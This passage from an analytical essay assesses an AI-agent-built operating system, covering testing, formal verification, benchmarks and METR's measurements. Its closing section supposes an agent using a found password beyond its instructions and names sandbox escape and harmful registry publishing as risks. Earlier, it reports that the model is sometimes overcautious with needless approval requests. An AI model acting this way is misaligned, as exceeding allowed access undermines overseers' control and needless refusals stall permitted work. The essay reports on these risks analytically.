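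A mistaken belief about a standard can have the same effect. Encrypted web servers normally answer on port 443. Internet protocols send a number's most significant byte first, so 443 travels as the bytes 1 and 187, but PC processors store the least significant byte first. If an agent wrongly believes the bytes don't need swapping, the laptop tries to connect to port 47,873. Another agent with the same belief may write a practice server that also reads the bytes in the wrong order. The laptop can then connect to the practice server and every test passes, but it fails to connect to a real server.

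Software from outside the team is a better test because the people who wrote it are unlikely to have made the same mistakes as the agents. Kurtzer could use Rocky Linux in this way for Ginux. A system with its own design has fewer such tests, but Anthropic's has at least two. The laptop's firmware must read the start-up partition, and Anthropic's servers must accept the sidebar's messages. If the sidebar in the video is live and no other computer helps it, the basic network code works with software that the agents didn't write.

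An outside security review also brings in people who don't share the agents' assumptions. Reviewers decide what each program should be able to reach, then read the code and look for ways around those limits. They can't read everything closely, because at 200 lines an hour one person would need about 17 working weeks for the 139,000 lines of Ginux. They may also miss a fault that an attacker later finds. AI models can speed up the review, but Fable 5.2's safeguards make it a poor choice for the job, and Punto Informatico recommends Mythos 5.2 instead. If those safeguards also applied to Anthropic's agents, the agents may have been less able to look for security holes in their own code than to write it.

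### What it took to prove a kernel correct

Testing covers only the cases somebody tries, whereas a formal proof can cover every input and every order of events, within the limits of its assumptions. The best-known example for an operating system is seL4, a microkernel (a small kernel that leaves drivers, file systems and windows to separate programs). Its developers specified in formal logic how the kernel should behave, then proved that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. This rules out whole classes of error, including writing past the end of a reserved area of memory.

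Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covered. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. The project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and a good deal of new research.

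Since 2009, the seL4 project has found no case in which verified code departed from its specification. Over the same period it has found defects in code that seL4's correctness proof doesn't cover, such as the start-up code and the version for several processor cores. A test of C compilers also suggests that proofs help prevent errors. Researchers used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to look for compilers that translate them wrongly. They tested CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, for about six years of processor time. Its 2011 development version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such error.

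seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains what could still go wrong. The proof takes it for granted that the hardware works, and that the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. An early journal article, *seL4*, had to assume a correct compiler as well, but on some processors the team now also verifies the compiler's output. A further proof shows that programs can't read each other's secrets without permission, but it doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, such as how long an operation takes.

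The seL4 proof assumes that devices don't overwrite the kernel. This assumption would matter a great deal on a laptop, where disks and network cards usually copy data into main memory without going through the processor. If a driver gives the network card the wrong address, the card may overwrite the kernel, even if every line of the kernel is correct. The drivers for such devices therefore need proofs of their own.

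The developers still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some cover the unverified parts, and others check whether the specification describes the kernel the developers meant to build.

### What a proof checker can settle

Agents may have made the effort of formal proof a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2009, when the seL4 proof was completed. In Martin and colleagues' account of the first Fermat proof, agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, 65 times as many lines as in the seL4 proof. The two proofs use different languages, so their line counts are only roughly comparable.

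Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to accept the theorem. Lean reduces a proof to small steps that must follow fixed rules, and a small program checks each one. If an agent leaves a gap, the check fails, however convincing the agent's explanation is. A mathematician only has to trust the checker and confirm that the final statement, with its definitions, is Fermat's Last Theorem. The seL4 team relies on the same principle, since Isabelle limits how much code everyone must trust, and a separate program can recheck its proofs.

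A checker can settle whether software meets a specification, but the specification for an operating system is hard to write. Fermat's theorem fits in one line, but there is no complete statement of what a desktop system should do. Designers can reasonably disagree about what should happen if two programs save the same file at once, or if the disk fills up halfway through a save, and a proof covers only the answers they write down. Suppose the specification for the essay's file system requires only that reading a file returns the text most recently saved, and ignores power cuts. Agents could then give a valid proof that the faulty version is correct, even though a power cut could still destroy the essay. Other requirements, such as a screen that is easy to read, can hardly be expressed in formal logic.

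### How much should a prototype have to prove?

Suiche's article, narrated by an AI agent that calls Suiche "my human", argues that writing a kernel has become much easier than establishing that it can be trusted. The article is about the Windows-style kernel, but the argument applies equally to Anthropic's. A kernel belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that every other part has to rely on. A new Linux driver plugs into a kernel that other people wrote and maintain, but a new kernel has no trusted software underneath it, and an error in it can undermine the security of every program above. Since Fable 5 wrote its kernel faster than Suiche could review it, the article concludes that a kernel can boot while its correctness is still unknown, and that nobody should rely on one in that state.

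The article adds that even with better checking, somebody would have to take responsibility for the code and be able to repair it when a security hole turns up. It predicts that agents will rewrite ordinary programs first, then libraries and drivers, and kernels only near the end.

One reply is that a prototype doesn't have to meet this standard, because it can show that agents can build such a system even if it isn't fit for daily work. Kurtzer takes this position with Ginux, listing its development status as "concept" and not claiming that it is ready for real use. Suiche's argument is about relying on a kernel rather than building one, so this reply doesn't contradict it.

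Formal proof can't be the standard in every case either, because most people use systems that have none. They trust Linux and Windows partly because millions of computers have run them for decades and engineers have repaired many of the faults they found. Anthropic's system has neither a proof nor that history, so trust in it would have to come mostly from tests. Crash tests and fuzzing can run unattended in an emulator and would take far less than 25 person-years. They would be worth running even for a prototype if people will sign in to the Claude sidebar, because the system would then have to protect a password and a private conversation.

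## What does the demonstration show about long autonomous software work?

The demonstration suggests that models like Fable 5.2 can carry out large software projects with little direction from people, since agents built a working operating system and Fable 5.2 led them for eight days. It's reasonable to accept that agents built the system, because Anthropic has shown it on video and would have much more to lose than gain by faking it. Even a poor prototype with this many parts is a large piece of software. It's less clear how much of the leading the model did by itself, and a single prototype can't show how well it would do on other projects.

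### What it means to lead for eight days

A model may need prompting to keep working for eight days. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, Anthropic warns that the model sometimes ends its turn before a long task is done. It may list the remaining work, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Developers can add an instruction to persist, or have the harness send reminders, as Anthropic did in the 1,000-agent Fermat run. The model would still be leading the project in both cases. But if the lead stopped and listed ten unfinished jobs, and the engineer replied that the network driver should come first, the engineer would have made one of the lead's main decisions. Anthropic could still describe that run as eight days of continuous work.

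The guide also says the model may start more subagents than a task needs, so some of the 1,000 agents may have added little. Agents sometimes become too cautious and ask for approvals they don't need. If that happened during the operating system run, either a person approved the requests or the engineer had told the agents in advance to go ahead without approval.

### One success out of an unknown number of attempts

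The launch coverage mentions no failed attempts at the operating system, but there may have been some. If each run has a 20% chance of success, ten independent runs will produce at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company could then release an impressive video of its best run even though most runs fail. A customer planning a similar project needs to know the success rate, which is hard to estimate from one success.

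Anthropic had time for five eight-day runs in a row before the launch, or more in parallel. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations of an early version of the model on 23 September, 47 days before the launch. A very low success rate is still unlikely. At 1%, Anthropic would have needed 69 runs for an even chance of at least one success, and each full run probably cost at least several thousand dollars. Failed runs may have cost less, because an engineer could stop one that had no working kernel after two or three days.

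Anthropic may also have tried several kinds of project and shown the one that went best. Its launch post credits the new models with three working electronic devices and solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, so the operating system isn't an isolated success. But an announcement naturally lists successes. Anthropic was more open about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, describing early attempts that failed.

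### New code and old code

An operating system is a difficult project, but it suits agents in several ways. Textbooks and public source code explain how the parts work, and an emulator shows within seconds whether the kernel boots. Nobody was using the system yet, so the agents could change any part without losing a customer's data. Because the engineer wanted a prototype, the lead could probably leave out a feature that proved too difficult.

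Many professional programmers spend most of their time on existing programs. Suppose an agent tidying up a company's billing program finds a line that skips every customer whose number starts with 7. Those customers came from a firm the company bought years ago, and another program sends their bills. The only person who remembers this works in accounts. If the agent takes the line for a mistake and deletes it, the program still passes its tests, but several hundred customers receive two bills.

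Requirements also change during a long project. After a month, the customers may want the billing program to handle a second currency when every part of it assumes there is only one. In the demonstration, an engineer asked for a prototype and watched the result eight days later, without requesting any such change in between.

Years of maintenance test the quality of the code in ways that eight days can't. Anthropic warns in its guide that a coding agent may repeat existing code instead of merging it. If an operating system has four copies of the code that checks a file name, all four can work on the day of the demonstration. Two years later, a programmer might fix a security hole in one copy and leave it in the other three because they don't know those copies exist.

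Other evidence suggests that the model can work without good documentation. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking it to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable 5.2 read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours of the keys and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. This was a small job with immediate feedback, though.

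The launch post also gives one example of large-scale work on old code. Anthropic says the new models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". A migration moves existing software to something new, such as another programming language or database, usually without changing what it does. Such projects can be enormous, but the old program can serve as a test for the new one. If both give the same answers to a million requests, the migration has probably gone well. In the billing example, the agents would copy the strange line about customer numbers without needing to understand it. The post describes the models as helping engineers, who may have made many of the decisions. "Infeasible" may mean that the work would have cost too much, rather than that people couldn't have done it.

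An earlier report supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it shared a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had compressed months of engineering into days. Stripe used it to make a change across a codebase of 50 million lines of Ruby code. This is evidence that the models can work on existing projects as well as new ones, but it doesn't show that they can maintain such a codebase for years, deciding what to change as well as how.

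### Elapsed time and human effort

The run took eight days, but its length doesn't measure how much human work it replaced. If all 1,000 agents were active throughout, they worked a total of 192,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work for one person. But the agents may have spent many of those hours on false starts, duplicated tasks and waiting, so the total doesn't indicate how long programmers would have needed.

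The amount of human effort the agents replace also depends on what people would have done without them. A company that needs an operating system for a new device would probably adapt Linux, which might take a small team a few months. If agents write a new system for the device instead, they save the company only those few months, even if the team would have needed ten years to write the same system by hand.

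People also have to spend time on the agents' work. Suppose programmers would need 10,000 hours to write a system of 100,000 lines. With agents, an engineer spends 10 hours on the request, reviewers spend 500 hours reading the code at 200 lines an hour, and programmers spend another 1,500 hours on repairs. The total is 2,010 hours, about a fifth of the time programmers would need without agents. For a prototype that nobody will rely on, people could skip most of the review and repairs and save far more time.

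METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured people's working time directly. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not measure how long people would take without AI. Anthropic could similarly record how many hours its engineers spent on the operating system, including time answering questions and reviewing code.

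### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks can measure success rates because the model attempts many tasks and the published score includes the failures. The table gives the results from Anthropic's product page for three benchmarks relevant to long software work.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Demanding programming tasks, judged by production standards | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
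| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering with tools | 69.9% | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, judged by whether a client would accept the result | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

The AI Epoch, a newsletter, describes FrontierCode as a benchmark from Cognition that judges solutions to difficult tasks by production standards. A program can therefore run correctly and still fail, for example if other programmers would find it hard to maintain. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the version used in June, but Cognition has since revised the benchmark, so that score isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

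The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including design, architecture and video as well as programming. It tests whether the model can take a client's brief and deliver a finished product, so it comes closest to measuring whether a model can carry out a project with little direction. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score and nearly doubled that of Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran it at "high" effort, the third-highest setting for how much the model thinks. Mowshowitz argues that this score alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. Still, the model failed on almost six out of ten projects, so a client would want to check each delivery.

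### How a model can build an operating system and fail half of a benchmark

The demonstration is good evidence that the agents can find and fix their own errors when the emulator or a test exposes them. If a project had 1,000 parts and agents got only one attempt at each, even a 99% chance of success per part would give a perfect result only about four times in 100,000. So the agents must have made many mistakes and repaired most of the serious ones. This may explain how they built a complete operating system despite the score of 49.1%.

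Repeated attempts can make success much more likely when a test reliably shows which ones failed. An agent that succeeds half of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. In a benchmark, the agent can often run its own tests too, but it usually has one final submission and can't see the hidden tests that decide its score. Retrying also doesn't help if the agent misunderstands the task in the same way every time.

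Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, because tasks that every model solves are no use for ranking them. Suppose they collect 1,000 programming tasks, find that older models can solve 900, and keep only the other 100. A new model that solves 49 of those, as well as the 900 easier ones, scores 49% on the benchmark even though it can solve 949 of the original 1,000. Much of the code in an operating system probably resembles the 900 tasks, since it does things that programmers have done many times before.

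A benchmark task also has fixed requirements. If the task is to write a driver for a certain Wi-Fi chip, a driver for a wired network card fails. The team building the operating system could have made that substitution, and the video would still show a laptop with a network connection. A prototype may therefore have many working parts partly because its builders left out the parts that didn't work.

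### METR's time horizons

METR tries to summarise a model's abilities in units of human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of those that take four hours, and 20% of those that take 16. Its time horizon is four hours, whether it takes ten minutes or two days to finish a four-hour task.

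The operating system can't simply be placed on this scale, because nobody has measured how long people would take to build it, and a single success doesn't show that a model would succeed half of the time. The run lasted eight days, but the model's time horizon could be much longer or shorter than that.

Horizons for the strongest models are hard to measure even with METR's full set of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long they would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation,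 but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

METR extended the measurement in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models do much worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 have improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on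 such tasks within a year, so this weakness may not last.

An operating system requires both kinds of work. It is easy to check whether a file survives a restart. But testing in an emulator can't show whether the system should keep old versions of every file, or how much disk space to use for them, because that depends on what its users need.

The gap also appears in companies' own work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from a general index of benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the method, since Naam didn't use direct measurements of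 each model's horizon. But even if the true gap is a tenth of that size, it would be a mistake to assume that a model that can do a month of well-defined work can also do a month of ordinary office work.

### The pace of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research and development at a company that uses such models every day. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

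METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace rose by 90% and AI contributed about 70 percentage points of that, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect for an entire company, but modest next to a demonstration in which one engineer's request seems to produce the work of a large team. Both results can be true because research also depends on experiments that take days to run and on decisions about what to try next, so much faster programming may speed up the whole process only moderately.

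The estimate also has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. But METR did see that evidence, whereas no outside group has reported inspecting the operating system.

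METR reached similar conclusions when it evaluated individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had been able to solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

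### "Jagged AGI" and a bazooka

Mollick is more enthusiastic than METR but finds the same weakness. Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, and Mollick's is an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because it does expert work in many areas but has clear gaps in others.

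In one of Mollick's tests, Fable 5.2 didn't notice several problems with its work until he pointed them out. It rebuilt a famously difficult 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website, with a section on each of 35 major works. It had other agents criticise the text and check the facts, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's comment.

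If the operating system project went the same way, the engineer may have greatly improved it with comments that took only a few minutes. A person who gave "little direction" may therefore have spent few hours on the project but still been important to it. Agents can't easily replace these comments by reviewing each other's work, because a dull or confusing desktop doesn't cause a crash that would alert them.

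Mollick's business test is closer to a project that goes on for years. Asked to start a business that would need only 20 minutes of attention a month, Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas and designed a newsletter about upcoming public construction projects, using documents from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students. But the model seemed to treat infrastructure that didn't exist yet as easy to create, and he stopped the experiment before learning whether the model could run the business. He thinks a few hours of human work a week might supply what was missing.

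*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave the two models and four others real tasks from its own work. None of the six met the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, describes a similar problem in a biology exercise. The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

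Mowshowitz compares Fable 5.2 to a bazooka, which sums up the advice to keep it for the hardest jobs, and finds Opus 5.5 better for editing. One benchmark of office work in Anthropic's table fits this view. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders check the results against a list of requirements, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead when judges compare whole documents. Its rating is 1800 against 1785, which on the usual scale means it wins about 52% of direct comparisons.

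Anthropic also recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. A customer who wants a button moved or a small bug fixed gains little from a model that can lead 1,000 agents. So the operating system is better evidence about the most ambitious projects than about most programmers' everyday work.

### Conduct during unattended work

The longer agents work unattended, the more chances they have to do something nobody authorised. For example, an agent might find a password that lets it download a missing tool. Using it could save hours of work, and the finished system would look the same. Mowshowitz's review of the system card lists two such risks that Anthropic examined in the new models: escaping sandboxes and publishing harmful content in public package registries, which programmers use to share code. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from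 misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the "low" rating for the new models, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. A video of the finished operating system can't show whether any agents exceeded their instructions during the eight days, but the logs of their tool calls could.
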